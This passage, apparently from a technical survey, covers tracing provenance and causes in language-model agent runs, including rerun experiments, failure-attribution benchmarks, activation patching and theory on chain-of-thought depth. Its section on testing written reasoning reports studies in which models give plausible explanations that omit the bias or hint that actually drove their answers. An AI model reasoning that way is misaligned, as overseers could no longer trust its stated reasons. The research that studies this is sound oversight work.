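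To see whether the fixes still mattered, he recreated five old failures in copies of the repository. He ran each task three times with its fix and three times without, using Claude Sonnet 5.5. The agent finished four of the five tasks, and in three of those, the old mistake didn't happen even without the fix.

This is weaker evidence against the rules than it may sound. Only one replay removed a written rule and also reached the situation the rule was for. That rule told agents to check the newest log entry before quoting a decision, and Sonnet 5.5 did so in all three runs without it. In another replay, a written ban on a punctuation mark stayed in place, and only the automatic check changed. The original mistakes also involved other models, and three runs are too few to show that a failure is gone for good. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi calls the results exploratory.

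Still, he sensibly proposes labeling each rule with the model version that made the mistake and a date for retesting the rule. His policy already required noting the reason in a change log, but nothing prompted anyone to check whether that reason still applied after a new model arrived.

The mistake that did return was failing to update a number. In all three runs without the check, the agent added a new instruction file but left an old count of such files elsewhere in the documentation. Stale documentation made up 48 of the 118 failures he recorded, although 35 of those came from a single day of audits. Like the old notes about file locks, these statements became false because the files had changed.

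### Records that agree because they are copies

The MD-80 crew's cross-checks can all succeed even when the speeds are wrong. Suppose the weight display shows 121,600 pounds when the aircraft weighs 132,000. The crew opens the booklet to the 122,000-pound card and sets the landing marker at 128 knots. The required speed rises with the square root of the weight, so the marker should be at about 133. The card matches the display, the spoken numbers match the card, and the two dials match each other, but all the speeds are too low.

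Roth, Mavin and Munro (2015), in *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, build on Hutchins's study and on a study by Henriqson and colleagues (2011) of why errors in calculating a cockpit's speeds are so hard to detect. They argue that both studies overlook the sequences of movement that pilots learn through practice. Using simulator recordings and interviews, they found that pilots who fly several types of aircraft sometimes start a sequence that belongs to a different cockpit. An analyst who compares the card with the dials won't find the source of such an error, because it lies in the pilot's training. The same difficulty arises when a model fills a gap with information from its weights.

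The data processing inequality explains why agreement between copies proves little. If a copy *Z* comes from a record *Y* alone, then *I*(*X*; *Y*, *Z*) = *I*(*X*; *Y*), so having both gives no more information about the fact *X* than having *Y*. Comparing them only shows whether *Y* was copied correctly. An independent check on the fact must use a source that doesn't depend on *Y*. Adding up the loading documents would independently check the aircraft's weight, unless the displayed figure came from the same documents.

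Agents produce many copies of this kind. A model might misread one test report and write "all tests pass" in its progress file, its summary and its final message. A reviewer who finds the claim in all three places has still seen only one reading of the report. Teams of agents have the same weakness. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents can pass errors along and persuade each other of wrong conclusions.

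Asking several models to check the same documents helps less than the number of checks suggests. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran three audits with each of three Claude models on a version of his repository that contained 47 known stale statements. One audit by Sonnet 5.5 found about half of them. Its three audits together found 64 percent, but they should have found about 87 percent if the audits were independent and every statement was equally easy to find. By the same calculation, all nine audits together should have missed fewer than one statement, but they missed twelve. Some statements were hard for all three models to find, even with repeated audits.

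### Checks that go back to the facts

Rereading the source is the most direct check, if the source still exists. Together, the nine audits found 30 of the 37 stale statements that contradicted another current file, but just two of the five that could be identified as stale only from the repository's history.

The agent also has to know that it should look for missing information. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and gave its location in the summary, scores didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the paper-reproduction test fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. One possible reason is that a summary that reads smoothly gives an agent little reason to suspect that anything is missing. This fits the VISTA results, where agents went back to stored blocks more often when a dashboard listed them.

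A test can avoid relying on written records. To stop the stale counts, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi used a program that counts the actual files whenever an agent tries to commit a change. If a number in the documentation is wrong, the program rejects the commit and prints the correct number. The agent corrected every count in both runs where it completed the task with this check in place.

However, tests have narrow coverage. Each time he added a check for one kind of stale statement, a different kind appeared within nine days. An agent that has misunderstood the request may also write a test that expects the wrong result, and passing that test only confirms that the code matches the misunderstanding.

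Another approach is to avoid retelling the information. In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent gives parts of a question to subagents. A subagent can save its work to a file and give the lead agent a short reference to it. Later steps can then use the findings without the lead agent restating them, so there are fewer chances to lose a figure or a source. This is a company's engineering advice about its own system, but the reasoning holds for any series of re-encodings.

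A file preserves its author's mistakes along with everything else, and it can change after someone has passed on a reference to it. Mieczkowski and colleagues note that agents working at the same time may act on stale information or overwrite each other's work. A reference to a particular Git commit would make clear which version of the file was meant.

Access to files also doesn't stop a model from reproducing their contents itself. Laban and colleagues repeated their editing test with four models that could read and write files and run code. All four scored lower than they had without tools, by about six points on average. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3 with tools and 71.5 without, and it used code alone for only 45 percent of its edits. When a model writes out a whole file to change one part, it can introduce errors in any line it copies, whereas a short program can change only the relevant lines.

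A scaffold can also keep instructions separate from the summary. Wang and colleagues built an extractor that picks out the user's constraints, keeps them in a separate list and attaches the list to the compacted context. More than 90 percent of the constraints then survived, and in multiple-choice tests the models followed them at least 93 percent of the time. An instruction that the extractor fails to recognise as a constraint is no better protected than before.

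## From a recorded path to a cause

The trace of the refunds run did not show whether the summary's words "South grew most" came from the agent's note or from the line the script printed. An analyst has to separate four claims about a state and a later output to settle such questions, because each claim needs different evidence.

| Claim | Example from the refunds run | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
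| The state was available | `notes.md` was on disk when the model wrote the report | A record of the files and of what the agent's tools could open |
| The state was in the model's input | The last input contained the summary but not the note | The exact input of that call |
| The output resembles the state | The summary and the report both name South | Both texts and a rule for comparing them |
| The output depended on the state | A different summary would have led to a different report | Reruns in which someone changes the summary |

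An output can resemble earlier text without depending on it. For example, a model that guessed at random among three regions would name South a third of the time without using any record. An output can also depend on text it doesn't resemble. A warning that the context window is nearly full can make a model stop work early, even if its final message contains no trace of the warning.

### Provenance records

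*From Agent Traces to Trust* sorts the links in a provenance record by the evidence that establishes them. Comparing two texts can show that one supports or contradicts the other, but showing that a step depended on something usually requires removing or changing that thing and running the agent again. The survey distinguishes these two kinds of link because a tool's output can change a decision without justifying it, and a false memory can cause an action without supporting any claim.

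The survey also sorts records by who or what made them. The software that runs the agent produces instrumented records, such as a log entry for a tool call. People or models infer other records afterwards by studying the run. The agent itself declares a third kind, such as a citation in its answer or its stated reasons. The survey calls declared records the weakest, since a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on one it never mentions.

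Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained a model to declare its sources in a form that others can check. Their agent answers questions about images, using seven tools that include text recognition, web search and a calculator. With each sentence of its answer, it names a tool call, copies the relevant part of the output and adds one of three labels:

- **Quotation** means that the sentence repeats what the tool returned, such as the word "Yamaha" on a motorcycle.
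- **Compression** means that it faithfully shortens a longer output.
- **Inference** means that it follows from one or more outputs by combining, comparing or calculating.

The training data came from ToolVQA, a collection of recorded tool runs with reference answers. ToolVQA doesn't specify which output supports which claim, so Yu and colleagues had a model write an answer and a source record for each sentence. They filtered the results in three stages, first removing wrong answers and badly formed records. Then they masked each cited piece of evidence and kept the record only if the answer or its sources changed. Finally, another model checked that the evidence was real and fitted its label. This left 14,183 of 23,655 examples. About two-thirds of the records in these examples are quotations.

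The masking stage tests whether the output depends on a cited tool result, but this can remove good citations. If two tools return the same fact, masking one may not change the output because the other still supplies the fact, and the filter then discards the masked tool's citation.

The table shows results for the same eight-billion-parameter model on 2,550 test questions. An answer counts as traceable if all its source records pass the checks.

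| Training | Correct answers | Tool calls | Traceable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 26.6% | 5,580 | – |
| Tool runs | 70.9% | 4,949 | – |
| Tool runs with source records | 73.6% | 4,034 | 77.5% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 3,486 | 93.6% |

In the last stage, the model received a reward only if its answer was correct and every source record passed. The reward was larger if the answer cited a larger share of the model's tool calls. Removing either provenance reward lowered accuracy by three to four points. No reported version used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers alone, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training. Yu and colleagues also emphasise a lead of 23.8 points over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that model was not trained for this test and also judged traceability.

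Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't prove the model used the evidence it cites. An agent might also use evidence it doesn't cite. In one run, the agent read the text in an image but never cited the output. Yu and colleagues call this step redundant, but the output might still have influenced what the agent searched for next.

### Why labels blur in a model call

Ordinary programs allow more exact provenance. Software can label each value with its source and pass the labels along with every operation. If a program computes `c = a + b`, then `c` receives the labels of both `a` and `b`. In the refunds script, South's first-quarter total would carry only the labels of the South records that Python added up.

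This works because the code specifies which values each operation reads. A model call offers no such list, because the network can use every earlier token when it computes the next one. The only safe rule is to give the output the labels of the whole input:

*L*(output) = *L*(token 1) ∪ *L*(token 2) ∪ … ∪ *L*(token *n*)

Here *L* is a set of labels, and ∪ joins the sets. The rule never misses a source, but the labels soon become too coarse to explain where a particular figure came from. Once the refunds agent has read the customer comments, everything it writes carries their label, including a figure it copied from the script. A security system can still use such labels, for example to block any payment that an untrusted message might have influenced.

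Passing a value by reference avoids the problem for that value. The scaffold stores the value outside the context window and gives the model a name for it, such as `top_region`. The model writes the name wherever the value should go, and the scaffold later substitutes the value. The value's origin can be traced exactly because the model never copies the value itself.

In the refunds run, the model could have written "`top_region` had the largest increase in the amount of money refunded". The scaffold would have filled in "South", with a label leading back to the script, but the sentence would still have been wrong because the model supplied the measure itself. Storing the script's whole printed line as one value would have kept the region and the measure together, but the decision to use that value would still come from a model call, which would blur the trace.

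### Changing a state and running the agent again

An intervention sets a state to a chosen content and leaves everything before it alone. Let *S* be the state, *s* its original content, *s*′ the replacement, and *Y* some feature of the output. The output depends on *S* in this situation if the replacement changes the probabilities of different outputs:

*P*(*Y* | do(*S* = *s*)) ≠ *P*(*Y* | do(*S* = *s*′))

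The "do" marks a change that someone made, rather than a difference found in the logs. Both sides need repeated runs because random sampling can change the answer even when the input stays the same.

Suppose a developer restores the refunds agent to the moment before its final message. She has it write the report 20 times from the original summary, which says "South grew most". She then gets 20 reports from a summary that says "South grew most in percentage terms". In this invented example, 12 of the first 20 reports wrongly give South the largest increase in money, compared with 3 of the second 20. The estimated effect is

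12/20 − 3/20 = 0.45

The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary if she repeated the experiment, is

√(0.60 × 0.40/20 + 0.15 × 0.85/20) ≈ 0.14

The 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.18 to 0.72. The missing words very probably matter, though the experiment measures their effect only roughly. If she had written just one report from each summary, she would have had only about an even chance of getting a wrong report from the original summary and a correct one from the fuller summary.

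Twenty reruns will miss smaller effects. If the second summary had produced 9 wrong reports, the interval would run from −0.16 to 0.46 and include zero. The developer would need about 170 reruns per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points.

The rerun must also start from the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They used a fixed list of actions instead of a model, so any difference had to come from the environment. Copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states. But they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The snapshots had omitted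 the position of the random number generator, and saving it removed every difference.

A developer who only compared the copies with one another would have missed the fault. The final grades never changed, so the fault may not matter for every question, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp sensibly ask researchers to report how closely their restored runs match the original. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) exactly replayed 70 of 94 recorded runs on real software repair tasks. The other 24 printed output such as random tokens, which differ every time.

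An intervention can change what the agent reads or the world it works in, and each tests a different cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Jiayuan Liu and colleagues, who replaced a record of 80 rounds of a social dilemma with an invented history of cooperation. One model's rate of cooperation rose from 6.9 to 97.4 percent. They also describe ChainSWE, in which agents fixing bugs succeeded 58.9 percent of the time when they started from a clean copy of a project and 36.5 percent when they inherited the results of earlier repairs. Correcting the history while leaving a damaged project in place would test only the effect of what the agent read.

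### Two copies of the same fact

The open link in the refunds trace needs a different experiment. During compaction, the model's input contained the printed line and, in the earlier call that saved it, the note. The developer could blank out the word "South" in either place, or in both, and write 20 summaries each time. These counts are also invented:

| What the developer blanks out | Summaries that name South |
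|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 20 |
| "South" in the note | 19 of 20 |
| "South" in the printed line | 17 of 20 |
| "South" in both | 2 of 20 |

Testing one copy at a time would suggest that neither matters much. Changing both shows that the summary depends heavily on the pair, and that either copy alone is usually enough. The remaining two summaries could be guesses. Writing "North" in just one copy would test which source the model follows when they disagree, but the result may not show how the model uses them when they agree.

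The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the credit. It takes the two copies in each possible order, restores them one at a time, and averages what each adds. Restoring the note first raises the share of summaries that name South from 0.10 to 0.85, and restoring it second raises it from 0.95 to 1.00. Its credit is therefore

½ × (0.75 + 0.05) = 0.40

The printed line gets 0.50 and the note gets 0.40, which add up to the total rise of 0.90. These numbers divide the effect fairly, but they don't mean that the note supplied 40 percent of the summary.

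*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the same method for the opposite case, where two mistakes cause harm only together. Correcting either mistake prevents the harm, so testing them separately gives each the full blame. On an artificial model where each step's true share was 0.455, Shah's program assigned them 0.44 and 0.45. Shah hasn't yet shown that it works as well on real agents.

The number of combinations doubles with every additional source. With ten possible sources, testing every combination 20 times would take 20,480 model calls. Methods for attributing an answer to its context therefore test only some of the combinations. Leave-one-out removes one part of the context at a time, so it misses redundant copies. ContextCite removes random groups of parts and fits a simple formula that estimates how much each part raises the probability of the answer. Because it sometimes removes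 both copies at once, it can give credit to each.

Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, tested both methods on records of what agents did. The questions in their benchmark are specific because an action can have several sources. When an agent cancels a flight, for example, the reason may come from the company's policy and the reservation number from the user's message. Their main test used runs by GPT-4.1, whose weights aren't public, so they measured the effects of removing text on three small open models instead.

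Leave-one-out ranked the correct source first for 32 to 45 percent of the questions, depending on which small model was used, and ContextCite did so for 37 to 42 percent. Liu and colleagues' combined system reached 64.5 percent, compared with 60.4 percent for the best large model that only read the record. The "correct" source is the one named in the benchmark's annotations, which human reviewers checked. Liu and colleagues say they trace the visible history of an action, not the causes inside the model. The result of a removal test might differ from an annotation and still be right if the same fact appeared elsewhere in the context.

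### Finding the step that caused a failure

Developers most often look for causes after an agent has failed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, in which a model reads the log of a failed run by a team of agents and identifies the agent and the step responsible. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. The benchmark has 58 runs from a hand-designed team and 126 from teams assembled by software.

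Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) collected results for several methods in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* and added those for their own method, EMFA, which maps how errors pass from step to step. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method identified the right step.

| Method | Hand-designed team | Software-assembled teams |
|---|---|---|
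| Random guess | 4.2 | 19.1 |
| Model reads the whole log at once | 5.2 | 15.9 |
| Model reads one step at a time | 6.9 | 17.8 |
| CHIEF, which builds a graph of causes | 29.3 | 45.6 |
| EMFA | 32.8 | 50.0 |

On the second set, simply asking a model did worse than guessing. The newer methods are much better but still wrong at least half the time. In EMFA's counterfactual verification stage, a model judges whether correcting a step would have helped, but it infers this from the log without rerunning the agent.

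Part of the difficulty is that Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 220 failures with complete inputs. The best method for reading logs found the right step in 30 percent of cases, and in 17 percent without the inputs and the description of the system. Rerunning the agent from suspicious steps raised the 30 percent only to 33. Experts who independently labelled the steps agreed well but not perfectly, so even a perfect method might not match every label.

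A method can also match the labels without reading the recorded run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step matched the label 67 to 96 percent of the time on the data they tested. Many of their agents failed by giving up, and by convention, the label marks the point where the agent gave up. They used replay to look for a step that had made success impossible, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. On those 66, naming the last step did little better than chance.

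The refunds run has no such step before the final message, because both files were still on disk. Correcting the note or the summary might still have prevented the failure.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores a diagnosis by its effect instead of using labels. A model reads a failed run and picks one action to replace. Software restores the simulated office to the moment before that action, and the original agent continues five times from the replacement and five times from its original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates. The runs from the original action act as a placebo, so a model gets no credit for a failure that would have gone away on a second try.

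Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models, raising the success rate by an average of 51.3 points over 62 failures, though its lead could be chance. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Requiring a strong model to change the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, so this shortcut, which works on labelled data, doesn't work here.

Canale and Soulis point out that an effective repair need not correct the original cause. Adding a line to the refunds script to print all six totals might have led to a correct report, although the script contained no mistake. The 62 failures also almost always recur when the agent tries again, so the results are less informative about mistakes that happen once by chance.

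Other researchers create failures whose cause they know. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 runs that originally succeeded but failed after its makers inserted one error into each. Researchers can reliably check a diagnosis against the inserted error, though these errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones agents make themselves. Reading a log is still useful for a first diagnosis. *VERSE* (2026) reports that log reading identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step that caused it.

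Rerunning a step can also lead the analyst to the wrong cause if they ignore the steps that follow. Shah explains that when an agent makes an early choice again, it also makes all its later choices again. An irrelevant first step can therefore appear to cause a failure that a later step caused. Shah's solution is to choose the latest step at which making the choice again still changes the outcome.

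### Testing written reasoning

A model's written reasoning often looks like an explanation of its answer. Researchers have tested whether it is one by editing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, and by editing the question to see whether the reasoning mentions the edit that changed the answer.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of worked examples. They reordered the options in the examples so that the correct one was always A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern that had influenced their answers.

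The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues edited a model's written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording it, then had the model finish. On some tasks these edits often changed the answer, while on others the model usually gave the same answer regardless. In 2025, Anthropic researchers repeated the earlier kind of test, slipping hints into questions, on models trained to reason at length. When the models used a hint, they mentioned it well under half the time.

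Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a 2026 experiment by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues that changed only the apparent source of a statement. The same wrong claim, word for word, appeared either in the model's own earlier reasoning or in a message from a user, a tool or a memory store. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from outside their own reasoning. An analyst who compares only the wording of two inputs would miss this effect, because the label on a passage is also part of the input.

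Despite these results, written reasoning can still affect what a model does. In Mouseli and Moayedi, for example, out-of-date notes led an agent to move locked files. Reasoning can also influence an answer without mentioning everything else that influenced it. If editing a passage of reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model may have read the passage and then worked out the same result again from the question, which is another case of redundant copies.

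For the refunds report, the first test would change a sentence in the reasoning, such as "the finance team will want the amount of money", and count how many reports changed. The second would remove "for Monday's finance meeting" from the request. If the reports then stopped mentioning money, but the original reasoning had never referred to the meeting, the reasoning would have left out a cause. An outside developer can't run the first test on a model whose provider encrypts its reasoning, because the developer can only keep or remove that reasoning.

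### Following information inside the model

Changing the input text shows that an output depends on it, but not how the network produces the output. Researchers who have the weights can intervene on the network's activations. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs that differ in one detail, save an activation from the first run, and use it to replace the activation at the same place in the second.

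Suppose one summary says "South grew most" and the other says "North grew most". Let *m* measure how strongly the model favours "South" over "North" as the next word of the report. If *m* is 4 with the first summary and −4 with the second, and patching one activation into the second run raises it to 2, the patch has restored

(2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75

of the difference. Repeating this for each layer and token position produces a map of where the region's name affects the next word. In the early layers it would probably be at the position of the name itself, and in later layers at the end of the input, where the model produces its next token.

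The method has the same weakness as changing one copy of a fact. If two parts of the network carry the information, patching one may have little effect. A patch can also create a combination of activations that would never occur in normal use, so the model's response may not reflect how it usually behaves.

An attribution graph covers more of the computation at once. Researchers replace parts of the network with a simplified version whose components are easier to interpret, then draw arrows showing how strongly each component contributes to others and to the output. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used such graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found components for Texas between the ones for Dallas and Austin. The graph describes the simplified version, which might work differently from the original, so they also tested this finding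 in the original model. When they replaced the Texas components with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

Both methods work best on one short answer from a single call. An agent's run can include hundreds of calls, and a graph for one call ends when the model writes a token. To continue, the analyst needs the external trace to show which file or program received that text, and when the text returned to the model. Naagarajan and Streif recorded activations throughout agents' runs, but used them to detect failures, by measuring how far each step's activations were from those in successful runs. Given one failed and one successful run, this measure ranked the failed run as more unusual about 79 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for a similar measure based on the text. The activations therefore contain signs of failure that the text measure misses, but this comparison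 can't show what produced those signs.

Outsiders can change the text they give most commercial models and count the results, but they can't read the activations and often can't make the model repeat its random choices. Pakhomov and Nijkamp couldn't get exact replay from the one hosted model service they tried. Without exact replay, nobody can rerun the call that produced a particular report with only the summary changed.

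The counts still put limits on the chance that the fuller summary would have prevented a given wrong report. In the developer's experiment, 60 percent of reports were wrong with the original summary and 15 percent with the fuller one. If those are the true rates, then even if all 15 failures per 100 runs with the fuller summary were among the 60 that failed with the original, the other 45 would have come out right. The chance is therefore at least 45 in 60, or 75 percent, and could be as high as 100 percent. More reruns would make the two rates more precise, but they couldn't show whether the report sent to the finance meeting would have been wrong even with the fuller summary.

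## How computing is divided between model, text and programs

Once reruns have shown that an answer depended on an earlier state, an analyst can ask how the agent got from that state to the answer. A language agent can transform task information by running a program in an interpreter, by writing out a series of steps, or within the activations of a single model call. These methods suit different tasks, and they differ in how much of the computation an analyst can read afterwards.

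### Programs that calculate and carry data

In 2022, Luyu Gao and colleagues described program-aided language models, in which a model answers a word problem by writing a short Python program. A Python interpreter then runs the program without the model, looking up variables, performing each operation and storing the results. The model still has to interpret the question and choose the right steps. The script in the refunds run divided the work the same way.

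A program can also carry data from one tool to another. Anthropic described a design for this in November 2025, for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other systems. For example, a user might want to copy the transcript of a sales meeting from Google Drive to a customer's record in Salesforce. With ordinary tool calls, the transcript enters the context window as the result of one call, and the model writes it all out again as an argument of the next. For a two-hour meeting, this could require processing an extra 50,000 tokens, and the model may make copying mistakes. In Anthropic's design, the model writes a few lines of code that fetch the transcript into a variable and pass the variable to Salesforce, so the transcript never enters the context window.

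The design also saves the agent from reading about tools it won't use. According to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, tool descriptions and results sometimes take up more than 50,000 tokens before an agent reads the user's request. If each tool is a file in a folder, the agent can open only the files it needs. In Anthropic's example, this reduces 150,000 tokens to 2,000. Anthropic doesn't describe a test behind these numbers, and other tasks may save much less because the saving comes from loading fewer tool descriptions.

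Some data can pass through the agent's work without reaching the model. In another of Anthropic's examples, the scaffold replaces customers' email addresses with placeholders in all of the model's input, then restores the real addresses when the program sends them to Salesforce. An analyst who has only the model's inputs and outputs could read the program but not the addresses it moved. Developers also need a secure environment for running code that the agent has written.

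### Programs that call the model

Ordinary code is poor at some parts of a task, such as deciding whether a question is asking about a person or a place. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the program call a model for those parts. Their scaffold works like this:

1. It starts a Python session and stores the user's whole prompt in a variable.
2. It tells the main model how long the prompt is, shows it the beginning and explains how to read the rest.
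3. The model writes code that can search the prompt, cut it into pieces and send the pieces to other model calls, often inside a loop.
4. The scaffold runs the code and keeps the results in variables. It shows the main model only a short part of anything the code prints.
5. The model writes more code until it has set a variable called `Final`, which the scaffold returns as the answer.

The prompt can therefore be much longer than the context window. The limit on printing stops the model from printing the whole prompt into its window. A later set-up in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) cuts off each code block's output at 20,000 characters.

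Zhang and colleagues tested the design on four tasks. In CodeQA, the agent answers questions about large collections of code. For BrowseComp-Plus, the document-search test from the VISTA study, they gave the agent 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the agent must label nearly every line of a long list and combine the labels, and in OOLONG-Pairs it must consider nearly every pair of entries. The table gives scores in percent and input lengths in tokens.

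| Scaffold for GPT-5 | CodeQA (23,000 to 4.2 million) | BrowseComp-Plus (6 to 11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a programming agent, with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive design without model calls from the program | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
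| Recursive design with model calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 alone got nothing right on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents didn't fit in its window of 272,000 tokens. Putting them in a file or a variable solved most of that problem, and OpenCode did slightly better than the recursive design. The input for OOLONG-Pairs fits easily in the window, so lack of room can't explain why GPT-5 alone scored 0.1. The program can loop reliably over thousands of pairs and call a model to interpret each entry. When Zhang and colleagues removed those calls, another model, Qwen3-Coder, had to use keyword rules instead.

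These comparisons don't hold the model strictly fixed. The program's calls went to the cheaper GPT-5-mini, and the compaction agent used GPT-5-nano for its summaries. The recursive design answered a BrowseComp-Plus question for 99 cents on average, while just reading all the documents with GPT-5-mini would have cost $1.50 to $2.75. But on OOLONG, the recursive design cost about three times as much as GPT-5 alone.

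Moving work into programs can also make results worse. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 long problems made of parts that depend on one another. The recursive design raised its score from 36.6 to 93.0 percent in chess and from 53.6 to 86.7 in logic, but lowered it from 26.0 to 5.6 in mathematics and from 40.4 to 11.0 in computer science. With hints on how to break the problems up, the mathematics score rose to 32.0 and the computer science score to 46.0. The model could evidently solve more of the parts than it had with its own programs, so much of the difficulty was in planning how to divide the work.

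### Why one pass has a limited depth

In written reasoning, the model makes every change itself, without an interpreter, and what the text adds depends on how the network works. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Layer 10 can use what layer 9 computed for this token and the tokens before it, but nothing from layer 11. A transformer can do a huge number of operations in parallel, but when each step needs the result of the one before, the number of layers limits how many steps fit into one pass.

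The model produces a token after its last layer, and that token enters the first layer on the next pass. Every layer can then use any result that the token records. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that this is the only way a transformer can pass information from later layers back to earlier ones.

Suppose five cups labelled A to E stand in a row, and someone swaps two at a time. A model that writes the order after every swap would produce the right-hand column of this table.

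| Positions swapped | Order after the swap |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 1 and 2 | E C D A B |
| 4 and 5 | E C D B A |
| 2 and 3 | E D C B A |

The model needs only the previous row and the next swap to write each row, so a row takes no more sequential work after six thousand swaps than after six. However, a mistake in one row carries into later rows. If the model writes C E A B D after the second swap and does everything else correctly, it ends with E B C D A. An analyst can find the mistake by checking each row against the one above.

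A three-line program could do the same job by keeping the order in a variable and updating it in a loop. It wouldn't make that mistake, but like the refunds script, it normally wouldn't log its intermediate results.

A model that has to answer at once can do neither. It could still combine neighbouring swaps instead of following them one by one, because two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement. Six swaps become three rearrangements, then two, then one, which takes three rounds. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. A network with enough layers could handle quite long lists this way in a single pass, if training had taught it the method. Because the number of layers is fixed, a long enough list would still need more rounds than the network could perform.

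### What the theorems say about written steps

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much written steps add. Let *n* be the length of the input and *t*(*n*) the number of tokens that the model writes before its answer. CoT(*t*(*n*)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve in this way, using the same weights for inputs of every length. TIME(*t*(*n*)) is the set that a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, can solve in about *t*(*n*) steps. Their main result is

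TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ TIME(*t*(*n*)² + *n*²)

where the right-hand side ignores logarithmic factors. The left half means that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The right half means that a Turing machine can imitate the transformer in roughly the square of the number of tokens. A second upper limit concerns memory, and together the limits give these cases:

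| Tokens written before the answer | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log *n* | Only problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log *n* |
| Proportional to *n* | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, and some problems beyond that |
| Any power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in a time that is a power of *n* |

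The first row comes from earlier work. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results for transformers that write no intermediate steps still put them inside TC⁰.

Tracking the cups fits the third row. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so a machine with 120 states can track them, and a transformer can do it by writing a number of tokens proportional to the number of swaps. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits can solve in about log *n* rounds. Most computer scientists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer can track five cups through arbitrarily long lists of swaps without writing intermediate tokens, though this argument does not work for four cups.

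All these theorems assume that the precision of the network's numbers grows with the logarithm of the total number of tokens. The left half of the main result needs three more assumptions:

- Attention, the process by which a token draws on earlier ones, goes equally to the best matches and not at all to the rest. Real networks give every token some weight.
- A token attends only to the tokens before it, and not to itself.
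- Each layer can pick out part of its input before rescaling it, which is slightly more general than the standard design.

The upper limits hold with or without these three. The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Because the theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, they can't be used to predict how many swaps a particular model will manage.

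Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that transformers can solve more problems when they write even slightly more tokens. For example, transformers can solve some problems with about *n*^1.01 tokens that no transformer can solve with a number proportional to *n*. Merrill and Sabharwal's result isn't precise enough to show this directly. It requires simulating a transformer with a Turing machine, and that machine with another transformer, which adds so many steps that the argument can show that transformers solve more problems with *n*⁹ tokens than with *n*, but can't show the same for *n*².

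Le and colleagues closed the gap by padding the input. They supposed that *n*^1.01 tokens were no better than *n*, then added meaningless symbols to the input of a problem that needs *n*^1.02 tokens. The padded problem needs about the same number of tokens, but that number is smaller relative to the longer input, so the supposed equality covers the padded problem and therefore the original. Repeating the argument would extend the equality step by step up to *n*⁹, which the cruder result has already ruled out.

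### Computing without written steps

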